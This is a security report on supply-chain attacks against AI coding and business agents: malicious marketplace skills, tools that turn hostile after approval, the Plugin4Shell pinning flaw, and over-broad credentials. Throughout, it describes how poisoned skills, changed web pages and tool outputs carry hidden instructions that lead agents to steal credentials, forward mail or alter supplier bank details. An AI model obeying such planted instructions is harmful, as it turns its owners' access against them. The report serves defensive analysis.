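Liu and colleagues studied many more skills and found far fewer malicious ones. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, but did not include ClawHub. Both sites mainly index skills that people have put on GitHub, for agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini.

The researchers narrowed the collection in three stages. First, they searched each skill's scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and used GPT-5.2 to look for hostile wording that a simple text search would miss. This left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait, for up to 60 seconds at a time, and recorded which files it opened and which addresses it contacted. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious. Finally, two of the researchers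 examined these independently and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that resemble malware, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

The two sites have since removed or delisted all 157 skills. This is some evidence that the classifications were right, though a site has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported.

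A typical skill combined several techniques. Of the 157 skills, 118 ran hostile commands or outside code, 107 tried to steal credentials and 90 sent data out. Liu and colleagues distinguish two strategies. "Data thieves" download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials, and made up 110 of the skills. "Agent hijackers" override the agent's instructions without downloading code, as the email skill did, and made up 16. Eight skills did both. A monitor for suspicious downloads would therefore catch most of the malicious skills but could miss the hijackers.

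One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, in sectors from finance to healthcare. The publisher used the same 26 lines of text in all of them to assure users that their credentials would never leave their machine, but the skills installed code from the attacker's server.

That publisher accounts for 58.5% of the 632 hostile techniques that Liu and colleagues labelled across the 157 skills. They found 84.2% of the techniques in the main text file and only 8.5% in executable code, and they conclude that scanners have to analyze a skill's prose. However, the 84.2% figure may largely reflect that publisher's template. The study also counts an instruction to download a program as text, even though the program does the harm.

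### Why the estimates range from 12% to 0.16%

Koi's rate of 11.9% is about 75 times the rate Liu and colleagues reported, and other estimates fall in between. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, judged 49 likely to be malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries, including ClawHub. Its detector flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed 400 of those as malicious.

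| Source | Where | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | 824 of over 10,700 | About 7.7% |
| *ClawdPwned* | OpenClaw skills | 49 of 2,556 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | 400 of about 150,000 | About 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two sites that index GitHub | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |

Timing explains much of the difference. Koi published its audit the day after the mass upload. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, its result would have been 6 out of 2,522, or 0.24%. Removing the largest publisher's 85 skills from the other study leaves 72 out of 98,295, or 0.07%. Together, these exclusions shrink the gap from 75-fold to about threefold, and the remaining gap is weak evidence of a real difference because Koi's count is only six skills. *ClawdPwned* examined a similar number of skills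 from the same ecosystem as Koi but found a rate one-sixth as high, perhaps because its snapshot predates the mass upload or follows the clean-up.

The marketplaces also get their skills in different ways. An attacker could upload hundreds of skills directly to ClawHub, whereas the two sites in the larger study gather skills already on GitHub, including many that their authors may never have promoted. This adds harmless skills to the total and lowers the rate of malicious skills.

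Finally, the studies required different evidence. Koi judged a skill by what its documentation and code would lead to. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved in an automated test, which might miss an attack that depends on a person opening a password-protected archive. They describe their count of 157 as a lower bound. When they rechecked 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed, 1.9% were missed attacks. Applying that share to all the unconfirmed candidates would add about 80 malicious skills and raise the rate to 0.24%.

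The same recheck found that 93.2% of the sample contained "dormant triggers" that had not gone off within 60 seconds. Many of these triggers were probably harmless. If all of them were hostile, nearly every skill that the first search flagged would be malicious, which is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that scanning skills without running them is right at most 1.1% of the time. Even in that case, the true rate would be about 4%, only a third of Koi's.

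These rates don't measure a company's chance of installing a malicious skill, because they are calculated by counting every skill equally, however many users it has, and employees don't choose skills at random. The risk was much higher than 12% for someone who searched ClawHub for a cryptocurrency tool on 1 February, but someone who used only the company's own skills did not face this risk.

### Malicious skills and vulnerable ones

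Much higher figures also circulate, but they count skills with vulnerabilities rather than malicious skills. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco report that puts the figure at 26% of about 31,000 skills. The percentages are so close that both may come from the same research.

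A vulnerable skill contains a weakness that somebody could exploit, but its author may have meant no harm. If an employee writes a skill for booking travel expenses and leaves a password in one of its files, the company can correct the skill. If a stranger publishes a malicious expenses skill that sends the company's passwords away, the company needs to delete it, change the passwords and find out what else the stranger reached. An automated scan can flag both skills because both handle passwords. Liu and colleagues object to the 26.1% figure on these grounds, although they also blur the distinction by calling the hostile techniques in their 157 skills "vulnerabilities".

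Some skills are vulnerable because of how they are designed. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 skills in which 17,822 took instructions from untrusted external sources. Together, these skills have 6.7 million recorded installations. Most may never harm anyone, but whoever controls the external source can change the instructions the agent receives.

### The altered Claude Code extension

Marketplaces also distribute plugins and extensions. SecurityWeek reported on 2 November that an attacker had replaced Anthropic's real Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious version (Arghire, 2026).

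According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the attack began at one of its suppliers, the AI hosting firm Fireworks. An access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks was exposed, and the attacker used it to copy stored records of coding agents' sessions. A few of these records still contained credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and find more credentials. On 29 October, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put altered copies of the extension on the cache, the server that holds ready copies for Cursor's users. Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor takes its extensions, never had the malware.

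The copies stayed up for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice* from the day of the attack, the extension collected details about the machine and its user, added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and tried to open a hidden connection for the attacker to log in through. Opening the connection required administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines, so Cursor believes this step usually failed. The extension still left files that kept retrying the connection, and uninstalling it did not necessarily remove them.

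Users had almost no way to notice. The name, publisher and marketplace were all correct, and many companies would have approved the extension. Of Yang and colleagues' four properties, only implementation integrity had failed. A careful user might spot a lookalike skill on ClawHub, but would have had to compare this extension with Anthropic's original file to see the difference.

### Downloads and victims

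Reports of these attacks contain much more information about downloads than about victims. Cursor states that at most 5,000 users requested and potentially received the altered versions. This is an upper limit on infected machines, and the attacker may have logged in to far fewer. The estimate comes from the company responsible for the marketplace, but that company also had the server records.

Antiy CERT found that 60 malicious ClawHavoc packages from one account were still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. A downloaded skill does nothing until the user installs the fake prerequisite, and some users must have stopped before that step. Others may have downloaded several of the packages. Neither Koi nor Antiy CERT reports how many people lost passwords or money.

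The largest installation count comes from a July 2026 campaign, which Li and colleagues describe from a report by the security firm Zenity. A malicious skill on the marketplace skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million installations. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets from programmers' computers and from the servers that build and test software automatically. Repeated automatic installations can inflate this count, like other download counts. Attackers also inflate counts deliberately to make a skill look popular, and Li and colleagues list this among the campaign's methods. Many companies could have lost credentials, but the installation count is weak evidence of how many did.

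Inflated counts also influence what people install. During ClawHavoc, one malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it. A company that approves only popular skills relies on a number that attackers can raise with automated accounts.

### What a user agrees to when installing a skill

Li and colleagues divide the life of a skill into four phases and organise these threats by phase. They list 19 kinds of attack in seven categories.

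| Phase | What happens | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | An author writes the instructions and any scripts | Hide a hostile instruction or script behind a harmless description |
| Distribution | A marketplace offers the skill | Copy a popular name, inflate the download count or take over a genuine publisher's account |
| Deployment | A user installs it and grants it authority | Gain far more authority than the user meant to give |
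| Execution | The agent loads the skill and acts on it | Steal credentials, change the agent's settings or send hostile instructions to other agents |

They also mark how strong the evidence for each attack is. The seven incidents they examined, some of which were researchers' demonstrations, cover 11 of the 19 attacks. They found no documented case of a skill spreading hostile instructions from one agent to another.

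Li and colleagues' most important point is that, in the third phase, a skill's instructions can direct the agent to do anything it is able to do, while the user has agreed only to what the skill declares. A user who installs the expenses skill might agree to let it read receipts and make entries in the books, but its instructions can also direct the agent to read the mailbox. They call the difference between what the agent can do and what the skill declares the consent gap. OWASP's separate catalogue for skills treats it as identity and privilege abuse.

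The approval is also broader than most people would expect. It covers every kind of action, including irreversible ones. It carries over to later sessions and still applies if someone changes the skill's text after installation.

For a demonstration in December 2025, researchers at the security group Cato CTRL built a skill disguised as an image-to-GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, a program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom, but the agent saw only the normal result that the script returned. The user had approved the skill to convert images, and the same approval allowed it to encrypt the disk.

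A skill's author can list the tools that the skill may use, but the Agent Skills standard does not require products to enforce the list. Claude Code uses the list, while Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it. A company could therefore test a skill in Claude Code, see the restriction work, and then deploy the skill in an agent where the restriction has no effect.

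Li and colleagues argue that closing the gap requires a change to the standard itself. In the meantime, a company can narrow it by running agents in a sandbox, which makes *A* smaller. It is hard to know how small to make *A*, because a skill does not have to state what it needs. A sandbox that blocks all network access would have stopped the GIF converter from downloading anything, but it would also break an expenses skill that has to look up exchange rates.

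A malicious skill is harder to remove than to install. The platforms that hosted the July skill removed it within twelve hours of hearing from Zenity, but copies remained in other repositories and on the machines of people who had installed it, because no mechanism exists for recalling a skill. Even deleting those copies may not be enough, since a skill that can write files may already have added instructions to AGENTS.md, which the agent will read the next time it starts.

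## Approved tools that later turn malicious

A company can keep out much of the malware found on ClawHub by reviewing every skill and tool before installing it. But a review covers the tool only as it was that day, and the agent may use it for years. A rug pull is a change that makes a tool malicious after someone has approved it. The term comes from cryptocurrency, where promoters of a new coin sometimes disappear with investors' money.

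An approved tool can turn malicious because its publisher is dishonest or because the publisher has itself been attacked. Either way, the company's agent may now be running something the company never reviewed. Suppose the company approved the invoice agent's converter in August. By October, the firm behind the converter might have published a hostile update, or an intruder might have published one in the firm's name. Somebody might have rewritten an online page of instructions that the converter relies on. If the company uses the hosted version, the firm could also have changed the code on its own servers without publishing anything. The August approval would still stand in each case, but the company would have to look in a different place each time to find the change.

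| What changes | Who changes it | What still looks right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher's code | The publisher | The package's name and owner | postmark-mcp |
| A trusted vendor's release | An intruder | The vendor's name and its official release channel | Amazon Q, Nx, LiteLLM |
| Content fetched from elsewhere | Whoever controls the address | Every file in the package | A skill for building landing pages |
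| A remote server's behaviour | The operator or an intruder | The server's address and its tool descriptions | The invoice agent's hosted converter |

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. It maintains an official MCP server, whose code is public on GitHub. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark was offering a copy of that code on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Paubox reports that Postmark said the package was not its own.

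The package worked as promised for 15 versions, by Koi's count. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address on another of the developer's domains. The agents' emails could include invoices, internal memos and password reset links.

The user and the model had little chance of noticing, because the model wrote a normal call with the right recipient and the package added the extra recipient afterwards. If the invoice agent had used this package, an employee asked to confirm each email would have seen the correct supplier and text. In Invariant Labs' mail experiment, by contrast, a careful person could have spotted the wrong address in the call itself. A scanner that looked for tool poisoning would also have missed the change, because the package's code changed but the tool's description stayed the same.

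Koi's monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behavior had changed, and Koi's researchers then read the code. They asked the developer for an explanation, but he deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but existing ones continued to copy mail.

Koi calls its estimate of the damage a "guestimate". It assumes that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads are in active use, which gives 300 organisations. If each sends 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Only the download count is a measurement. The calculation also treats every active download as a separate organisation, although one company can easily account for several.

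The estimate looks high given the package's total downloads. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total at just over 1,643 before the package disappeared, so Koi's figure for one week is nearly as large as the package's lifetime total. Some of those downloads were presumably of clean versions. Individual companies could still have suffered serious harm, since someone who receives a password reset link may be able to take over the account.

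Accounts differ on how long the postmark-mcp package was harmless. Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate for months and become part of a team's daily work before it turns malicious. But Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), an advisory from 26 September, tells anyone who has used the package since mid-September to assume exposure.

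If the later dates are right, all 15 clean versions came out within about two days. That is hardly long enough to earn users' trust, so they more likely trusted the name Postmark. The case would then be as much an impersonation as a rug pull, and a company that checked the package's publisher would have rejected it from the start. Whichever dates are right, a company that read the code of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong with it.

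### Cloned skills with a delayed payload

The July 2026 campaign on skills.sh that reached 1.7 million installations followed a similar plan on a larger scale. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers cloned existing skills and published them under lookalike names. The copies did nothing malicious at first, but once they had a solid number of downloads, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect credentials and send them away.

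This makes the installation count even harder to interpret. It adds up installations across a family of skills, so someone who installed three of them is counted three times. It presumably also includes people who installed a skill while it was still harmless. Whether they lost anything depends on whether their copy was ever updated, which the total does not show. Zenity could not say how many people the campaign affected.

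The stolen credentials included tokens for Git, which programmers use to manage code, and for package managers. Such tokens can let an attacker change a project's code or publish a new release in its name. One successful rug pull can therefore let the attacker compromise packages that other companies already trust.

In August, Zenity (2026) announced wider research on malicious skills. One skill went undetected for several months, during which it gained more than 250,000 installs and reached the top 150 in a popular registry. Another silently replaced the skill that Claude uses to create new skills. A company that had reviewed and approved the original could then be running the replacement because an employee had added a different skill.

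Zenity launched a free scanning service with the announcement. The service runs a skill in a sandbox containing fake credentials and records what the agent does. This should catch hostile behaviour that reading the files alone would miss, but a cloned skill still in its harmless phase has none to record.

### Amazon Q

Attackers who compromise an established vendor's release process can reach its existing users without building an audience of their own. This happened in July 2025 to Amazon Q Developer, an extension that adds an AI coding assistant to the editor Visual Studio Code. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traces the incident to a GitHub token in the configuration of the service that built the extension. Somebody used the token, which had overly broad permissions, to add malicious code to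 the extension's public repository, and the code went out to users in version 1.84.0.

The code ran when a user started the extension. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* describes it as an attempt to call the Q Developer CLI, the assistant's command-line version. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), the planted commands were meant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Because the attacker relied on the victim's own AI assistant, they did not have to write a program to find and delete these. The assistant might also already have had permission to change both the disk and the company's cloud account.

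The attack failed because a syntax error in the code prevented its call to the assistant from succeeding. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had changed no customer's systems, according to the copy of the bulletin in OffSeq's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild*. AWS has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone could download the extension containing the code, so outsiders could check whether it worked.

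Checking the publisher's name would not have helped, because the name was correct. Comparing the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with Anthropic's original could have exposed the changes, but in this case the original itself contained the malicious code. Delaying updates would have protected a company still on the previous version, but one that had just approved and pinned 1.84.0 would have kept the malicious code until someone moved it to 1.85.0.

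### Nx and LiteLLM

A month later, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release altered versions of the build tool Nx. The malicious code ran during installation and, as in OWASP's draft account, used AI assistants already on the machine to help search for secrets. An assistant can search an unfamiliar disk based on a general request, without the rules that ordinary malware needs to identify files worth stealing.

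Unlike the code in Amazon Q, this code worked, and it posted the secrets it stole to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. This made the thefts unusually easy to confirm, but it also let strangers copy the secrets before the owners noticed.

In March 2026, attackers who had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials uploaded a malicious release to PyPI. Their code did not rely on a model following malicious instructions. LiteLLM was an attractive target because a machine that runs it is likely to hold keys for several model providers.

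Help Net Security reported nearly 47,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM package, which shows how fast a bad release can spread when software installs the newest version automatically. The download count doesn't measure how many organisations lost credentials. Developers who had never chosen LiteLLM could also have received it as a dependency of another package.

These three attacks require different responses. With Amazon Q, a company mainly had to find and remove version 1.84.0. An affected user of Nx or LiteLLM had to remove the package and replace every credential the package could have read, because an attacker can still use stolen keys after the malware is deleted.

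### A harmless skill that pointed to a changing page

A skill can become malicious without any change to its files. The security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which collected details about a user's brand and then built them a web page. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill then appeared to be as popular as the repository. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, few of whom would read a skill's instructions before installing it.

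The skill was supposed to use Stitch, a real design tool from Google. It told the agent to follow the documentation at a web address and contained no installation commands. The address included the name Stitch but belonged to AIR, and at first it led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into skills.sh, examined the files they received and marked the skill as safe.

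After enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that had instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but an agent that follows such instructions is just as likely to run a harmful script.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the case from traces left on GitHub, including the submission, the maintainers' review and the skill's main file. The main file was still there on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. Its instructions tell the agent to treat the online documentation as the "ground truth", to install the Stitch software if it is missing, and not to bother the user with technical details. They also forbid the agent to display the user's access key.

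Hoppe points out that an honest author might write every one of these instructions. Documentation for a new product does change often, most users don't want to hear about installation steps, and hiding keys is good practice. The only thing wrong with the file was the address, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know or look up where Google keeps the Stitch documentation.

The public file and its history confirm part of the story. A well-known repository accepted the skill, the skill's text contained no malicious code, and it sent agents to a domain that wasn't Google's. There is also independent evidence that the scanners are weak. The Hacker News reports that the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh three weeks before AIR's report.

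AIR counted the 26,000 agents from the email addresses that its script sent back, and nobody outside the firm has confirmed the total or the claim that it included corporate accounts. The firm was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills and advertised it at the end of the report. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September, makes the stronger claim that the firm "seized control of over 26,000 agents", though the script had only collected addresses. A hostile script could have done much more, depending on each agent's permissions and whether the agent ran in a sandbox.

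Criminals had already been submitting clean skills and keeping the harmful part on a website for months, according to The Hacker News. Many legitimate skills also keep some of their content on a website. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch outside content are risky because that content can change after a review.

### Plugin4Shell and the pins that agents did not check

Pinning is the usual defense against hostile updates. In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in how four coding agents pinned plugins. The flaw affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

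Marketplaces for these agents often list a plugin by the location of its Git repository. Git identifies each saved version of a project, called a commit, by a 40-character hash. It also has branches, which are names that people choose and can point to different commits over time. After reviewing a plugin, a marketplace can record the hash of the commit it reviewed, and the agent should then install only that commit.

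The agents asked Git for the commit with the recorded hash but never checked what they received. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git allows a branch to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash, and chooses the branch when a name could refer to either. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore give a branch the same name as the approved hash and put different code in it. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the approved version. In Gemini CLI, a branch with a different misleading name had the same effect.

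Pinning a plugin requires recording a commit's hash and comparing the fetched plugin against it, but the agents left out the comparison. Constantin reports that one more line of code would fix the flaw. After fetching the plugin, the agent would check which commit it has and stop if that differs from the pin.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account of the fixes with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

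| Product | Status on 27 September 2026 | What the vendor's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Release notes that do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin hashes |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google had moved consumer users to another product in June |

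The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 gave companies no particular reason to update quickly. The flaw also had no CVE number as of 18 September, so a scanner that checks a company's software against the public CVE list would not have flagged it. GitHub's Copilot documentation described pinned plugins as protected against this kind of change to a branch.

The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline are best read as an estimate of how many people used the four products. An attacker also needed control of the repository behind an installed plugin, whether as its original author, as its new owner, or through a maintainer's stolen account. AIR's earlier research suggests that this condition is not hard to meet. By the firm's own count, 925 skills already in use, on 134,000 agents, were hijacked through their repositories.

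A more important limit in AIR's report is that GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the main version of the attack required a plugin hosted elsewhere. A marketplace could have blocked that version by accepting only plugins on GitHub, but this would have excluded other hosts that the agents officially support. The restriction would not have helped Gemini CLI users. For the other three products, an attacker could probably have replaced far fewer plugins this way than the number of users suggests.

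The flaw is still serious because it affected the companies that had taken the most care. They had reviewed a plugin and pinned it, so they had good reason to think they were protected from hostile updates, and the agent's own report would have reinforced that belief. Companies that never pinned their plugins were already exposed to such updates, but they knew this or could have known.

### Remote servers whose descriptions stay the same

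With a remote server, there may be no file to compare. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security lab at the Chinese company Tencent, distinguishes an MCP tool's description from the server, which is ordinary code that does the work. The model reads and trusts the description, but nothing in MCP ties the description to the code.

The operator of the converter can therefore rewrite the program without changing its description, name, address, certificate or list of parameters. If the company had recorded a hash of the description in August, it would still match in October. The tool might even still convert scanned invoices into text, as its description says.

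If the new program also keeps a copy of every invoice, the agent still receives the same text as before, so no test of the converter's output could reveal the change. The company would have to trust the operator or audit the operator's machines.

The converter might replace a supplier's bank account number on an invoice. Anyone who compared the text with the original scan would see the difference, but the company uses the converter so that its staff don't have to read the scans. An attacker could also alter only invoices above a certain amount, or only those from one customer, and convert the rest correctly. Two of the malicious routers hid their tampering in a similar way.

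One kind of rug pull poisons an approved tool by changing its description. This is easier to catch than a malicious change to the server's code, because the host has to fetch the new description before the model can read it, and the company's software can then compare it with the approved version. An attacker who controls the server and only wants data the tool already receives, such as invoices, doesn't need to change the description and risk detection.

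The operator may also make such a change for innocent reasons. The converter firm could switch to a cheaper supplier for text recognition and start sending it the invoices. It could also move its servers to another country or sell the business. The tool's description would still be accurate, but the service would no longer handle the company's data as it did when the company approved it. Whether this matters depends as much on the contract as on security software, and a contract can at least require the firm to announce such changes.

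A hosted tool that turns malicious is also harder to investigate than postmark-mcp was. Koi could compare version 1.0.16 with the previous version, find the added line and tell users which release to look for. The company cannot trust a hosted converter's version number, because the operator supplies it. If the company learned in December that the converter had been altering account numbers, its own records would not show when this began, so the accounts staff would have to compare every payment since August with the original invoice.

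## What a compromised tool can reach inside a company

If an AI agent sends every scanned invoice to a malicious converter, whoever controls the converter can copy them all. Any further damage depends mostly on what the agent's credentials allow it to read, change and send, so two companies that install the same converter can suffer very different losses.

Suppose one company gave its invoice agent a mailbox that receives nothing but invoices, and a database login that can only create draft entries for a bookkeeper to approve. Another company was in a hurry and gave its agent the finance director's mailbox and an administrator's login. The converter returns hostile instructions, and both agents follow them:

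| What the agent tries to do | Agent with narrow access | Agent with broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Forward old mail to an outsider | Sends invoices | Sends contracts, salary letters and password reset links |
| Change a supplier's bank account | The database rejects the change | The next payment goes to the attacker |
| Delete accounting records | The database rejects the deletion | Years of records may disappear |

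The first company is still at risk, because a busy bookkeeper may approve a draft that contains a false account number. But the attacker has to get past the bookkeeper every time, and the drafts leave a record of each attempt.

### The confused deputy

The converter has no access to mail or accounts in either company, so it gets the agent to use the agent's access. This makes the agent a confused deputy, as in tool shadowing. The term comes from Hardy's short 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

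Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The folder also contained Tymshare's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in the folder, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

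Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, Tymshare and the user. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was using when it opened a file. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who could not have done the same thing directly. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when Tymshare later added the extra permission.

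The invoice agent can go wrong in much the same way:

1. The agent sends a scan to the converter.
2. The converter returns the text of the invoice with an extra passage, written as if by the supplier. It gives a new bank account and asks for copies of the last six invoices at a new address.
3. The agent takes this as part of its job and calls the database tool. The database checks the agent's credential, which allows changes to supplier records, and stores the new account number.
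4. The agent finds the six invoices in the mailbox and sends them with the mail tool. The mail server accepts the message because it comes from an authorised account.

The database and the mail server both correctly identified the caller, but neither had any information about who had prompted the call.

An agent's possible misuses of its authority are harder to list than the compiler's. A programmer could in principle list every place where the compiler wrote a file, although Hardy found that even such a list did not make the remedy clear. The invoice agent, however, may misuse any of its tools at any step, depending on what it has just read. Yang and colleagues note that this misuse requires no human approval at the moment it happens and may be hard to detect or reverse afterwards. They also say that companies grant the excess authority because they want their agents to finish the task.

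Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, for an attack on a server that logs in to another company's service under a single identity on behalf of all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, a browser cookie records the approval. An attacker can then send the user a link that starts a login for the attacker's own client, and the service skips the consent page because it finds the cookie. This attack does not involve misleading a model, so the document's advice about consent pages is good but would not have stopped the invoice agent from changing the account number.

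### Broad, long-lived and shared credentials

An attacker who steals a credential can use it without going through the agent. Many of these credentials are tokens from OAuth, the standard behind most buttons for connecting one account to another. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. The program receives an access token, which usually expires soon, and often a refresh token for obtaining new ones. Each token has scopes, which define what its holder may do.

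The scopes are often wider than the task requires. In an example from the Model Context Protocol guidance, a server advertises every scope it supports and the client requests them all. Anyone who steals the resulting token can reach files and databases unrelated to the original task, and cancelling the token breaks everything that depends on it. The guidance recommends that clients start with a few harmless scopes and request more as they need them. However, it also lets a client request every advertised scope if the server does not specify which scopes to request, so a client that follows the guidance can still end up with far too much access.

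Permissions also tend to accumulate, which OWASP includes in its MCP list as "scope creep". For example, somebody might give the invoice agent permission to correct supplier records during a busy week and never revoke it.

MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025, but many servers still rely on pasted API keys. One reason is that many of the services people want to connect do not support OAuth, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). Unlike a short-lived token, an API key may keep working until somebody cancels it, so a thief could still use a leaked key months later.

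Sharing credentials increases what a compromised tool can reach. If the database tool and a reporting tool use the same login, an attacker who compromises the reporting tool can do everything the database tool can, and it may be impossible to tell from the logs which tool made a change. Token passthrough is a less obvious form of sharing, in which an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it unchanged. MCP's authorization rules forbid this, partly because an attacker who compromises one service could then use its tokens at others.

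Local servers may unintentionally share credentials, because a malicious local converter may be able to open the host's configuration file and read the mail server's API key. Giving each tool its own key offers no protection in this case.

### Servers that employees install themselves

The security team can only limit the authority of tools it knows about. Suppose an accountant finds the approved converter slow, so they add another one to an agent on their laptop and connect it to their work mailbox. OWASP calls such unapproved installations shadow MCP servers. Developers, researchers and data scientists often set them up for experiments or convenience, with default passwords or loose permissions.

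The accountant probably meant well, and the second converter may not be malicious, but it runs with the accountant's access, which may be far broader than what the company gave the invoice agent. Nobody has reviewed the tool or is watching its traffic. If its supplier announces a breach, the security team won't know that the company has a token to cancel.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, a breach at one supplier exposed data at many companies. Drift, a product of the sales software firm Salesloft, runs AI chatbots on companies' websites. Many customers had used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The fullest first-hand account, by Google's threat researchers, is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It describes how attackers used stolen tokens to export large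 amounts of data from 8 August until at least 18 August.

The attackers presented valid tokens to Salesforce and queried it for users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. They did not need to mislead a model or exploit a flaw in Salesforce's own platform. A chatbot that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the theft, which could also have happened through a connected product with no AI in it.

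*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a notice to clients from the law firm McDermott, reports that the attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June. The intrusion therefore began months before the thefts from Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the number that lost data could be smaller.

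Google assessed that the attackers were mainly after more credentials. They searched the exported data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company, all of which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but this could not protect a company whose cloud key was in a stolen support case.

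Companies also had to act on incomplete information. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) reports, did not mention the token theft. When Google published its warning on 26 August, Salesloft was saying that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google reported that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company that had closed its investigation because it didn't connect Drift to Salesforce would have had to reopen it.

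The attackers could still reach only what the tokens gave them access to. In the email thefts, this meant accounts that somebody had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

### One flaw at a host of 3,000 servers

Drift's customers were exposed together because one supplier held tokens for all of them. MCP hosting services can concentrate access in the same way. Smithery is a marketplace that also runs MCP servers for their developers. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, showed how one weakness in Smithery could expose almost everything it hosted.

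To publish a server on Smithery, an author supplies the code and a file that names the folder to build it from. Smithery's software did not check that this folder was inside the author's project, a flaw known as path traversal. GitGuardian's researchers named a folder one level up and obtained files from the machine that built the servers. One file contained a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company that hosted Smithery's servers.

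The build machine had the credential so that it could store finished software packages. The credential also allowed control of the machines in Smithery's account, which held 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers. The researchers confirmed they could run commands on a hosted server, then recorded its incoming traffic, which contained a customer's API key for a search service. An attacker could have repeated this across the platform or altered the servers' replies to mislead customers' agents.

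The path traversal flaw exposed only one folder on one machine, but the excess permission turned it into a threat to thousands of servers. According to GitGuardian, most MCP servers log in to other services with long-term keys, so a thief would also have had plenty of time to use whatever they collected.

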